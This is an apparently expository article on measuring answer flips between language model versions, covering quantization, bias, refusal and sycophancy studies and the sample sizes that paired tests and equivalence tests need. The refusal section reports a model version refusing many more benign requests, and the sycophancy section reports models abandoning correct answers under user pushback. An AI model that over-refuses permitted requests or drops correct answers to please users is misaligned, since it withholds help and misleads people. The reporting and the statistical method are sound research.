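Most published flip counts come from research on compressing language models. The usual technique, quantization, saves memory by storing a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits. Developers usually check that the compressed model behaves like the original by comparing the two models' accuracy scores. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, argued that developers should also count flips. Across six forms of quantization and seven question-answering tasks, accuracy moved by at most about 2%, but flip rates were often 5% or more and reached 13.6%. Only an 8-bit version of the GPTQ method left nearly all the answers unchanged.

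Like Kübler and colleagues, they don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those would raise the total by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the model's use closely resembles the test, but they argue for counting flips because most uses don't resemble it closely. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, compressed models with many flips gave worse replies than the originals, according to both GPT-4's scores and a reading of the replies.

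### Why wrong answers become right

It is hard to see why compression would correct about as many wrong answers as it spoils right ones. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer on a four-option question can change to any of three other options, only one of which is right. Models also usually start with more right answers than wrong ones.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the "top margin", their term for the gap between the probabilities a model gives to its first and second choices. When the gap is small, a slight disturbance can swap the two. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were less stable. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

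A round-number example shows how much of the balance this explains. Suppose a model with those rates of change gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression changes 30 of the right answers and about 53 of the wrong ones. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains 18 right answers and loses 30. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points, while 4.8% of the scores flip. The gains and losses would cancel completely only if 57% of the changed wrong answers became right.

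Dutta and colleagues say only that the share of changed wrong answers that become right is typically higher than a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. Their 43% figure suggests it is much higher. If 100 flips on MMLU split evenly, 50 wrong answers become right while another 43 move to a different wrong option, so the share is 50 out of 93, or 54%. This would make sense if the right answer was often the model's close second choice.

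Uncertainty also predicts flips in tests of social bias. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed ten models in five ways and compared the 50 compressed versions with the originals on 13 sets of questions. They measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over the possible responses. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. On most question sets, fewer than 2% of the confident responses changed, while 10% to 20% of the uncertain ones did. When they trained a model to be less certain before compressing it, more of its responses flipped, although they caution that the training may also have changed the model in other ways.

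Run-to-run noise is also greatest where a model is uncertain, so an evaluator would expect this link whether compression or noise caused the flips.

### Limiting the noise without a repeat run

Neither study reports a repeat-run control in its main results. Even so, a comparison that produces very few flips puts a limit on the noise. Suppose the original model gets a question right with probability p_A and the compressed model with probability p_B. The chance that one run of each gives different scores can be written as

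p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) + (p_B − p_A)²

The first two terms are the average of the two models' noise levels, 2p(1 − p) for each. The last term can't be negative, so the expected flip rate between two versions is at least their average noise, and the original model's noise is at most twice that flip rate.

The 8-bit GPTQ models in Dutta and colleagues' tests had very few flips, so the original models must have given nearly the same scores from run to run. The many flips from other methods on the same software must then come mainly from compression, which either reversed answers or made them less consistent. But SmoothQuant ran on different software, and Kübler and colleagues' reruns showed that a change of software can flip scores by itself, so some of SmoothQuant's flips may not come from compression.

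This argument is harder to apply to Hua and colleagues. They also tested an 8-bit method, but their main figures for it count significant changes in total bias scores, not flips. For their multiple-choice questions, they read the option probabilities directly, without random sampling, which should keep noise low. Their conversations are more vulnerable to noise because each model wrote replies over five turns, and even without sampling, a rounding difference in an early reply can change everything that follows.

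### What 1,707 comparisons add up to

Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons shows how common cancellation is in the public record. It covers models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some comparisons come from an archive of compressed models, mostly based on models from 2023, that volunteers submitted to a public leaderboard. The rest come from newer compressed versions of Llama 3.1 that a single vendor released and tested.

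| | Volunteers' models | Vendor's models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 | 1,707 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Median net change, ignoring its sign | 2.6 points | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Flip rate divided by net change | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Significant on the exact McNemar test | 26.5% | 6.1% | |

The second-to-last row divides one median by the other. Calculating the ratio for each comparison and then taking the median gives 3.9. This excludes the 145 comparisons with no net change, for which the ratio is undefined. Those comparisons had a median flip rate of 7.2%.

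Singh notes that the ratio is almost the same for both groups, and concludes that newer methods cause fewer flips but hide them to the same extent. But the ratio also depends on the size of the test. If 16 flips each go in either direction at random, the average difference between the two directions is 3.1, so there are about five flips for every net change. With 100 random flips, the average difference is 8.0 and the ratio is nearly 13. A median flip rate of 12% produces 16 flips in a test of about 130 questions, and many of Singh's comparisons are small. Five flips for every net change is therefore roughly what chance would produce if compression were equally likely to flip answers in either direction.

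Exact ties are also unsurprising in tests of this size. Sixteen random flips split evenly about 20% of the time, while 15 or 17 can't split evenly. Flips cancelled exactly in 7.5% of Singh's comparisons. The survey therefore doesn't show that anything other than chance balanced the flips.

Singh used stored results, and the survey has no repeat-run control. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, between 1.3% and 2.8% of scores flipped. That much noise would account for at most a fifth of the median flip rate among the volunteers' models, but a quarter to more than half of the median among the vendor's. The newer compression methods may therefore change model behaviour less than their 4.8% flip rate suggests.

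A separate experiment by Singh comes closer to having a control. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to decide how to compress a model. Singh applied both to four models, repeating the compression with five different samples, and tested the compressed models on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the method with the higher score depended on which sample Singh used.

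In one of these combinations, Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems, GPTQ averaged 74.3% and AWQ 73.7%. The two methods' scores differed in 17.7% of cases, 9.1% in GPTQ's favour and 8.5% in AWQ's. Changing the sample, which a developer would normally consider a harmless detail, moved GPTQ's accuracy by up to 4.8 points and AWQ's by up to 3.5, compared with the 0.6-point gap between the methods.

Scoring can affect results even more. When Singh changed the rule for extracting a final answer from one model's text, the model's measured accuracy on the maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the text was identical. A paired comparison needs to use the same extraction rule for both sets of outputs.

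### What readers can check in claims of equivalence

Singh also audited public claims that compressed models were as good as their originals. The search covered research papers on compression methods, official model pages and vendors' documentation. It found 17 claims, but Singh dropped one because the quoted sentence did not appear in the source.

None of the remaining 16 sources specified in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Ten made the claim without a number, using words such as "negligible", and the other six gave only the measured result. Three of the 16 released item-by-item results for other tasks, but none did so for the tasks behind its claim, so nobody outside those organisations can count the flips on those tasks.

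Most of the tests that could be assessed were large enough. Five claims could not be assessed because they gave too little information or used a measure with no right or wrong answers. For the other 11, Singh used flip rates from similar models in the survey to estimate how many items a test would need to rule out a difference of two percentage points. Ten had enough items. The eleventh, the original GPTQ paper, used 1,838 items against an estimated 2,010, and would have had enough if the flip rate had been slightly lower.

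Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. The audit covers only 16 sources, too few to establish how common these practices are. Two separate sessions of a language model extracted the details and a human resolved differences between their results, but no second person checked the coding. Within this group, though, the main problem was missing information, since most of the tests that Singh could assess had enough items.

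### When the total "did not change significantly"

The best-known figure from Hua and colleagues is that up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased with, in their summary's words, "no change in aggregate bias scores". Their criterion was that the change was not statistically significant, which does not mean the score stayed the same. If 21 of 100 responses flip, 15 towards bias and 6 away from it, the exact McNemar test gives a non-significant p-value of 0.078, even though the share of biased responses has risen by nine percentage points. With 1,000 responses and the same flip rate, a rise of up to about 2.8 points could still not be statistically significant.

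Testing many scores at once widens the difference. When each change in total bias score was tested separately, 17.8% of the changes were significant. After Hua and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, 11.4% were. More than a third of the significant changes lost that status, although the correction did not alter the models' behaviour.

The 21% figure comes from the multi-turn conversations, where a repeat-run control would have been most useful. Llama Guard 3, another model, classified those replies as biased or unbiased. On some other sets of written replies, only 40% to 55% of the changes it flagged were real, and Hua and colleagues treat the flip rates there as upper bounds. Two multiple-choice sets had flip rates of 13% to 14% without a significant change in the total. These lower rates are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a model's classification of free text.

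Totals can also hide opposite changes for different social groups. Averaged over all the compressed models, biased responses fell by 1.1% for questions about short people and rose by 1.6% for questions about men. For the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, they fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men.

Hua and colleagues' headline figures are larger, with a fall of 14.1% for one group and a rise of 18.6% for another. In places they describe these as changes within the same model, but their detailed results show the fall in a version of Qwen 2.5 14B and the rise in a version of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Both figures are also the extremes from many combinations of model and group, so they would probably be smaller if measured again, because of regression to the mean. The 10.3% and 7% are a better guide to how far groups can diverge within one model.

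### Refusals that moved one way and refusals that cancelled

Weidener and colleagues provide the clearest refusal data because they ran each prompt five times, which lets readers check for noise. There were three flips each way between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a flip rate of 0.9%, so the average noise of the two versions can hardly have been higher than that, even at a temperature of 0.7. The majority label stayed the same for every prompt.

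No majority labels changed among 141 prompts, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 2.6% for the true flip rate. If a cautious evaluator counted each of the 47 groups of related prompts once, the limit would be 7.5%. Weidener and colleagues' p-value of 0.683 for the 3–3 split is below 1 only because of the continuity correction.

In the step to Opus 4.7, by contrast, 23 prompts went from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none went the other way. Those 23 prompts had at most 115 trials between them, and they account for the 112 trials that became refusals. On these prompts, Opus 4.7 refused almost every time where its predecessor had almost always answered, which run-to-run noise can't explain.

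The result holds even if the 112 trials are not independent. Of the 23 prompts that flipped, 21 were benign requests, and each group of three prompts contains only one benign request, so the change affected at least 21 separate groups. A 21–0 split has an exact p-value of about one in a million. Refusals of benign requests rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while refusals in the most dangerous category were already at 100%. The evaluators reached the model through Anthropic's service, so the provider's filters, rather than the model, may have caused the change.

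In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) give an example of changes in refusals that cancelled out. They asked three models 900 questions about 176 images. None of the questions could be answered from the image alone, so a good response would decline. They repeated the questions with an added instruction, and another model labelled the responses.

One instruction told the model to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. Another told it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. All the questions were harmless, so this safety instruction should have made little difference. Three of the comparisons gave these counts:

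| Model and instruction | Refused both times | Refused, then answered | Answered, then refused | Answered both times | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, safety, after the question | 183 | 56 | 58 | 603 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, safety, before the question | 241 | 71 | 57 | 531 | −14 |
| InternVL3-8B, evidence, before the question | 233 | 6 | 356 | 305 | +350 |

In the first row, 114 of the 900 responses (12.7%) flipped, but total refusals only rose from 239 to 241 because flips towards and away from refusal nearly cancelled. With the evidence instruction, almost every flip was towards refusal. InternVL3-8B refused 183 questions both times, but for 53 of them it gave missing evidence as its reason in only one of the two runs.

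The 114 flips do not appear to be just noise, although Suresh and colleagues report no repeat-run control that could rule it out. With the safety instruction, refusals of context-dependent questions fell from 100 to 79, while refusals of questions with a false premise rose from 118 to 138. The other two types barely changed. Noise would be equally likely to add or remove refusals within each type.

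As a rough check, adding the fall of 21 to the rise of 20 gives a gap of 41. If the 114 flips had gone in random directions, the standard deviation of that gap would be at most √114, or about 10.7. The observed gap is almost four times as large. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because we picked the two types after seeing the results and treated questions about the same image as independent. Even so, noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The instruction probably changed the model's behaviour, and its effects on the two types of question cancelled in the total.

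### Flips that correct and flips that give in

Reporting the total flip rate instead of the net change avoids the problem of cancellation but loses the direction of the changes. Direction matters in research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Evaluators often push back on a model's answer and count how often it changes. The resulting flip rate combines cases where the model corrected a wrong answer with cases where it gave in and dropped a right one.

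Suppose two models each get 20 of 40 sums right, and each changes 10 answers after a user objects. Both have a flip rate of 25%, but the first corrects 10 mistakes and ends with 30 right answers, while the second abandons 10 correct answers and ends with 10 right answers.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar contrast in real models. They replayed a question and the model's first answer, added one line of pushback and asked for the answer again. The arithmetic part of the study tested six models on questions with known answers. When the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

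Whether a model showed its working may help explain these results. Without pushback, Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15% of its replies. Under four of the six polite forms of pushback, this rose to between 70% and 91%, and most replies with working ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any calculation. When it showed no working in reply to the opposing opinion, it switched sides 98% of the time.

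As a control, Huang and Zhang replayed every conversation without the line of pushback, still asking the model to answer again, and subtracted the flips that occurred anyway. On the longer calculations, Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time without pushback, and those flips would have counted as sycophancy if there had been no control.

They also used 240 moral dilemmas, for which they did not assume a right answer, so a flip could not count as a correction or a mistake. On these dilemmas, the form of the pushback determined which models looked most sycophantic. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the flip rate by 38 points for GPT-5 mini and 13 for Haiku 4.5. A mild challenge that offered no opinion raised it by 5 points for GPT-5 mini and 22 for Haiku 4.5.

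## How many prompts are needed, and when "no change" can be claimed

The number of prompts an evaluation needs depends on what the evaluator wants to report. The calculation differs for detecting a net change in refusals, putting an upper limit on the flip rate, and showing that the net change is too small to matter. Forty prompts can be enough to show that flips are rare, but are far too few to detect a modest net change or rule one out.

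### Detecting a net change

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a change of a given size if the change is real. Evaluators commonly aim for 80%. R. J. Connor published the usual sample-size formula for paired data in 1987, and Zarathu, a website with R code for such calculations, reproduces it. If ψ is the expected flip rate and δ is the net change the evaluator wants to detect, both as shares of the prompts, then

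n = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

If there is no true net change, the observed net change has a standard deviation of √(ψ/n), and it is significant under McNemar's asymptotic test when it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. If the true net change is δ, the observed values centre on δ, with a standard deviation of √((ψ − δ²)/n). For 80% of them to pass the threshold, δ has to exceed it by 0.84 times this second standard deviation. Setting δ equal to the sum of the two distances and solving for n gives the formula.

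For a flip rate of 25% and a net change of 10 percentage points, the two terms in the brackets are 0.98 and 0.41. Their sum squared is 1.94, and dividing by 0.01 gives 194 prompts. Other combinations need the following numbers:

| Flip rate | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points | To detect 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 | 77 | impossible |
| 25% | 783 | 194 | 47 |
| 40% | 1,254 | 312 | 77 |

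One cell is impossible because the net change can't exceed the flip rate. Halving the net change roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, while halving the flip rate roughly halves that number.

At a flip rate of 25%, a test on 40 prompts needs a net change of about 22 points to reach 80% power. With ten flips, that is about nine in one direction and one in the other. The test would detect a 10-point change only about 24% of the time.

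The evaluator has to estimate the flip rate before running the prompts, using a pilot or similar published comparisons. Guessing high is safer. Someone who expects 15% would use 116 prompts to look for a 10-point change, but if the true rate is 25%, the power is only 58%.

Connor's formula is an approximation. The manual for the SAS statistics software gives an alternative by Miettinen that tends to be slightly more accurate but can underestimate the number of prompts needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a simpler version of Connor's formula, with the same standard deviation in both terms, which gives 189 prompts instead of 194. Kotawala also simulated tests on 500 prompts with changes chosen to give 80% power. The median power was 79% for the asymptotic and mid-p tests and 76% for the exact test, so an evaluator who plans to use the exact test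 should add some prompts.

### Gaps that are too small for the test

Kotawala applied this arithmetic to public rankings of language models. The "resolution ratio" is the number of questions in a test divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if its ratio is below 1.

Of 40 comparisons between five open models on four tests, 11 were unresolved. All seven gaps of two percentage points or less were unresolved, and every gap above five points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions, Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten, and 4 of the 9 gaps were unresolved.

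A gap can be statistically significant and still be "unresolved". Significance at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, while a ratio of 1 requires 2.80. Because the ratio grows with the square of the gap, a barely significant gap has a ratio of about one half. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sentence endings, one model was right on 295 questions that another got wrong, and wrong on 249 that the other got right. The asymptotic p-value was 0.049 and the exact one 0.054. The test had 10,042 questions, about half of the 20,255 needed for 80% power.

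Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single comparison, the ratio adds no information to the p-value. Its main use is to show readers how large a test would have to be. When planning a new evaluation, it makes sense to use the smallest change that would matter in the formula, rather than a gap observed in earlier results.

Kotawala shows that multiplying the sample size from a calculator for separate groups by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels, can give half the number of pairs needed. With rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, this method turns 736 into 515, but the correct number of pairs is 1,028. The result is too small because the 736 allows for chance variation in only one of the two rates.

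Kotawala attributes the figure of 736 to a textbook formula and two common calculators, but doesn't claim that published evaluations contain the mistake. Readers can check their own calculator by entering the same rates. Two separate groups need about 1,470 prompts each, and multiplying 1,470 by 0.7 gives about the right answer.

Running many tests also increases the number of prompts needed. For 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction multiplies that number by 2.11, and Kotawala's unresolved count on the four tests rises from 11 to 14. Evaluators who check the result as they go and stop once it is significant also need a stricter threshold, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. On MMLU-Pro, a threshold that stays valid however often they check multiplied the required sample by 2.15.

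### Putting a limit on the flip rate

To show that flips are rare, an evaluator needs an upper confidence limit on the flip rate rather than a significance test. If none of 59 prompts flips, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95%. With 58 prompts it is 5.03%, so 59 is the smallest number that can put the limit below 5% (the rule of three gives 60).

A plan that depends on seeing no flips is fragile. Even if the true flip rate is only 1%, the chance of no flips in 59 prompts is 55%. Larger samples leave room for a few:

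| Flips allowed | Prompts needed for an upper limit below 5% | Chance of success if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The evaluator has to fix the number of prompts before the test starts. Someone who runs 59, sees a flip and then extends the test to 93 has had two chances to succeed, so the limit no longer has 95% confidence.

The limit also has to be above the run-to-run noise. If two runs of an unchanged model differ on 5% of prompts, no sample size can reliably show that the flip rate is below 5%. Researchers can measure this noise with a repeat-run control before they choose a limit.

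When flips are common, the aim is usually a reasonably narrow interval. At a flip rate of 25%, 40 prompts give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 290 prompts.

### Why a large p-value is not enough

A non-significant test alone does not show that refusals stayed the same. With 40 prompts and a flip rate of 25%, a test would usually miss a 10-point change, so a large p-value is likely whether or not such a change has occurred.

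This mistake is common elsewhere. In *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Lakens points out that no test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a test can rule out effects large enough to matter.

The standard method is to run two one-sided tests at an equivalence margin, the largest net change that still counts as no change. With a margin of 10 points, the evaluator uses one test to check for a fall in refusals of at least 10 points and the other to check for a rise of at least 10 points. If the tests rule out both at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the net change is smaller than 10 points in either direction. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the net change lies entirely between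 −10 and +10 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has its own 5% tail.

In the constructed example, the net change is zero with a standard error of 7.9 points. Each 10-point margin is therefore 1.26 standard errors away, but a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645. Both p-values are 0.10, and the 90% interval runs from −13 to +13 points. The evaluator has shown neither that the refusal rate changed nor that it changed by less than 10 points. With ten flips among 40 prompts, even an even split can't establish equivalence at this margin.

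Most of the comparisons that Singh collected from public records were inconclusive in the same way. With an equivalence margin of two points, 69% of the comparisons involving volunteers' compressed models showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference, and 4.9% showed equivalence. For the vendor's compressed models, the figures were 78% and 17.2%.

Equivalence and a significant difference can also occur together. Singh's totals imply that this happened in 11 comparisons. For example, a large evaluation might estimate a net change of one point so precisely that the interval excludes both zero and the declared margin of two points. The change is then real but smaller than the margin.

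### Choosing the margin

The margin has to be based on a judgement about consequences. For harmful requests, a developer might accept a rise of 5 percentage points in the refusal rate but a fall of only 2. Lakens allows different margins in the two directions for such cases.

When there is no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to test. That margin can be too wide to count as "no change". For 40 prompts at a flip rate of 25%, it would be about 23 points, so a rise in the refusal rate from 35% to 55% would fall within it. If the budget is too small to rule out a change of that size, it is better to report the result as inconclusive than to claim no change.

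Evaluators also need to choose the margin before seeing the results. In the constructed example, an evaluator could see the interval of ±13 points, then set a margin of 15 and appear to have established equivalence. An evaluator who chose margins this way could claim equivalence from almost any data.

### Whether a 10-point margin needs 155 prompts or 215

Singh gives a planning formula for equivalence tests, which assumes that the true net change is zero. With m for the margin, it is

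n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × ψ / m²

For a flip rate of 25% and a margin of 10 points, this gives 155 prompts. The 1.645 is correct, since each one-sided test has a 5% tail. The 0.84 is the 80% point of the normal distribution. It would be right if there were only one way to fail, but here chance could push the observed change too close to either margin.

With 155 prompts, the standard error is 4.0 points. The observed net change has to be at least 1.645 standard errors, or 6.6 points, inside each margin, so it must lie between −3.4 and +3.4 points. If the true change is zero, the observed change falls outside that range 40% of the time, 20% on each side, so the power is 60%, not 80%.

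To get 80% power, the evaluator can allow only a 10% chance of failure on each side. That requires the 90% point of the normal distribution, 1.28, in place of 0.84:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 215

*Some theory on equivalence trials*, an appendix to an online statistics textbook, derives this version, and Lakens uses it too. The flips in this example have a standard deviation of 50 points, so a 10-point margin is 0.2 standard deviations. For that margin, Lakens's table gives 429 people in each of two separate groups, and the paired design needs half that number of pairs, or 215.

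Singh's appendix justifies the 1.645 but not the use of 0.84 on both sides. The simpler version also appears elsewhere, including in *Sample Size and Power*, part of a Penn State online course. It works well when the true change is clearly closer to one margin than the other, because the test at the farther margin will then almost always succeed.

| Margin, at a flip rate of 25% | Singh's formula | With the 90% point |
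|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 155 | 215 |
| ±5 points | 619 | 857 |
| ±2 points | 3,865 | 5,353 |

The correction adds about 39% to every sample size that Singh calculates. With it, showing equivalence takes more items than detecting a difference the same size as the margin, the opposite of what the paper warns. At 80% power, detecting a 10-point change takes 194 prompts and ruling one out takes 215. The correction doesn't change the result of Singh's audit of published claims, because the ten evaluations that were large enough could resolve differences of half the margin or less.

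If only one direction matters, 155 prompts are needed. A developer who wants to show that refusals of harmful requests have not fallen by 10 points or more needs only one of the two tests, which is then called a non-inferiority test.

Both totals are too small if the true change isn't zero. Suppose the true refusal rate has risen by 3 points, which the developer considers harmless. The nearer margin is then 7 points away instead of 10, and 215 prompts give only about 64% power. The evaluator would need about 315 prompts.

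Singh also notes that, under the formula, the required sample depends on the flip rate and not on the difficulty of the questions. MMLU had a median flip rate of 14.0% among the compressed models, while GPQA, a harder science exam, had 4.8%. With the corrected formula and a margin of two points, MMLU needs about 3,000 questions and GPQA about 1,040. Singh cautions that flip rates measured on one kind of test or compression method may not apply to another, so developers should measure their own.

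### Equivalence tests with very few flips

These calculations use the Wald standard error, which is zero when there are no flips. In that case, a single prompt would be enough to claim equivalence.

Tango designed an equivalence test that still works in this case. If there are no flips, it can rule out a fall of 10 points with 25 prompts, but not with 24. The number comes from

n > 1.645² × (1 − m)/m

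which is 24.35 for a margin of 0.10. The constructed set of 40 prompts would therefore have been large enough if no answers had changed.

Tango also simulated cases in which the true difference was exactly 10 points, so a correct test at the 5% level should show equivalence no more than 5% of the time. With 30 pairs and all the flips in one direction, a Wald-type test did so 18.7% of the time in the worst case, and Tango's test did so 4.4%. With 80 pairs, the rates were 8.7% and 3.6%. The Wald test errs more often because a sample that happens to have few flips gives both a small estimated difference and a small standard error.

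### A separate limit on flips

An equivalence test on the net change puts almost no limit on the flip rate. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce 200 flips in each direction. The 90% interval for the net change is about ±3.3 points, which establishes equivalence at a margin of 5 points even though 40% of the answers changed. More prompts at the same flip rates would narrow the interval and strengthen the claim of equivalence.

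If "no change" is supposed to mean that individual prompts get the same treatment as before, the evaluator must also declare a maximum flip rate. For example, the claim might be that the net change is within 10 points and the flip rate is below 15%. Each part needs its own test, and both must pass before the claim can be made. Requiring both doesn't increase the risk of a false claim, so no Bonferroni correction is necessary, but it does make the claim harder to establish. With 54 flips among 215 prompts, split evenly between the two directions, the net change would pass. The flip rate would fail, because the observed rate is 25% and Wilson's one-sided upper limit is 30%.

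A low enough upper limit on the flip rate can show that the net change is small too, since the net change can't exceed the flip rate. For example, an evaluator who sees no flips in 59 prompts can conclude that both are below 5%. This is often the simplest approach for an update that should have changed nothing.

Tango objects to treating the flip rate as the main evidence of equivalence. Two identical treatments can give different results in the same patient if the patient's response varies, so a high flip rate may come from that variation rather than from a difference between treatments. Ideally, Tango would first test whether the average response rates are equivalent and then whether responses vary equally, but doctors can rarely repeat a treatment under the same conditions.

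Evaluators of language models can usually answer the objection by repeating a run and setting the limit on the number of flips in excess of this repeat-run control. A developer who cares about users' experience may also want to limit the total number of flips, since a changed answer affects the user whatever its cause.

### Five samples of a prompt are not five prompts

All these sample sizes are numbers of independent prompts. An evaluator can produce hundreds of rows from far fewer independent prompts by sampling each one several times or rewording a few templates.

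Suppose the evaluator in the constructed example runs each of the 40 prompts five times before and five times after the update, and every prompt gives the same label in all five runs. Pairing the runs produces 200 rows, but the last 160 only repeat what the first 40 already contained. Counting them as new prompts changes the conclusion:

| | 40 prompts | The same prompts as 200 rows |
|---|---|---|
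| Counts (a, b, c, d) | 9, 5, 5, 21 | 45, 25, 25, 105 |
| Net change | 0 | 0 |
| 95% Wald interval | ±15.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| 90% Wald interval | ±13.0 points | ±5.8 points |
| Within a 10-point margin? | Not shown | Apparently yes |

The same error can make a change look significant. If eight prompts flip one way and two the other, the exact p-value is 0.109. Counting each prompt five times gives a 40–10 split, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

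Rewordings of a template are usually similar without being identical. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, r. For paired data, they calculate it from the same scores of +1, −1 and 0 that give the net change. If the scores in a group are no more alike than scores from different groups, r is 0, and if they are all identical within each group, r is 1. For groups of k prompts, the variance of the net change is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor known as the design effect:

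1 + (k − 1) × r

If 20 templates have ten rewordings each and r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. A test that treats all 200 as independent would raise a false alarm about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Using several rewordings of each template multiplies the number of prompts needed by the design effect. To detect a 10-point net change at a flip rate of 25%, the evaluator would need 194 × 5.5, or 1,067, prompts from 107 templates. Writing 194 different templates with one wording each would give the same power.

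Even a small correlation matters when groups are large. Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each. For one pair of models, the correlation r was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, which raised the required sample from about 430 to 13,621. With this adjustment, 6 of the 9 gaps between neighbours were unresolved, up from 4.

The number of unresolved gaps depends on the choice of groups. When Kotawala split each subject in half, 5 of the 9 gaps were unresolved, and when the groups were four levels of difficulty, all 9 were. The difficulty levels came from the same models' scores, so they are a less natural choice than subjects. The adjustment also assumes that the 14 subjects are a sample from a larger set, so someone who wants to compare the models on exactly these subjects doesn't need it. The same applies to templates, but few people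 care only about 20 particular templates.

### Analysing repeats and rewordings

The simplest remedy is to reduce each prompt to one number. For each of the 40 prompts, the evaluator subtracts the share of runs refused before the update from the share refused after it. The mean of these differences is the net change, and their standard deviation divided by √40 is its standard error. If the prompts are rewordings of shared templates, the evaluator first averages the differences within each template, then does the same calculation on the template averages, with the number of templates in place of 40.

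Another option is a bootstrap that draws templates at random and keeps all the rewordings and runs of each one drawn. Drawing individual rows instead would treat the rows as independent and make the interval too narrow.

Cluster-robust standard errors keep all the rows but add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

standard error = √[sum over groups of (total deviation in the group)²] / number of rows

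Here a row's deviation is its score minus the average score. For the 200 rows above, the average is zero, so each of the ten flipped prompts has deviations that total +5 or −5. The squares of these totals sum to 10 × 25 = 250, and √250/200 is 0.079, or 7.9 points. This is the same as for the original 40 prompts, so the formula completely removes the false precision.

Resampling and cluster-robust standard errors both need a reasonable number of groups. If 200 rows come from only four templates, either method has to estimate the variation between templates from four examples, and adding more runs won't make the result reliable.

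Repeated runs can still help. If all the flips in the constructed example are run-to-run noise, averaging five runs before and five after divides the variance by five, so an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points needs 43 prompts instead of 215. Both designs use 430 responses, so in this case repeats are as good as new prompts. If the flips are stable reversals, repeats don't reduce the variance, and the evaluator still needs 215 prompts. A small pilot with repeated runs can show which case is closer to the truth. Without a pilot, new prompts are the safer choice because they reduce both kinds of variation.

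## Writing up the result

An evaluator who looks only at the totals could summarise the constructed example in one sentence:

> Refusals were unchanged: the model refused 14 of 40 prompts both before and after the update.

Both totals are correct, but readers will probably take "unchanged" to mean the model still treats requests as it did before. A full report gives the flips in each direction, the uncertainty in the net change and the result of a repeat-run control.

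### One table, two conclusions

Suppose the evaluator ran the old version twice and the new version twice, alternating between them. In both of the invented sets of results below, comparing the first old run with the first new run gives the earlier counts of 9, 5, 5 and 21.

| Labels across the four runs | Noisy model | Real reversals |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 23 | 29 |
| One differs from the other three | 10 | 2 |
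| Two refusals, both from the same version | 2 | 9 |
| Two refusals, one from each version | 5 | 0 |

The excess flip rate is the average flip rate between versions minus the average between two runs of the same version. Each prompt in the table's third row adds 1 to the total and each in the fourth subtracts ½. Dividing the total by 40 gives −0.5/40 for the noisy model and 9/40 for the reversals. For a single prompt, the expected excess is (p_B − p_A)², the squared change in its refusal probability, so it is zero only if that probability stayed the same.

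If the control shows noise, the finished paragraph could read:

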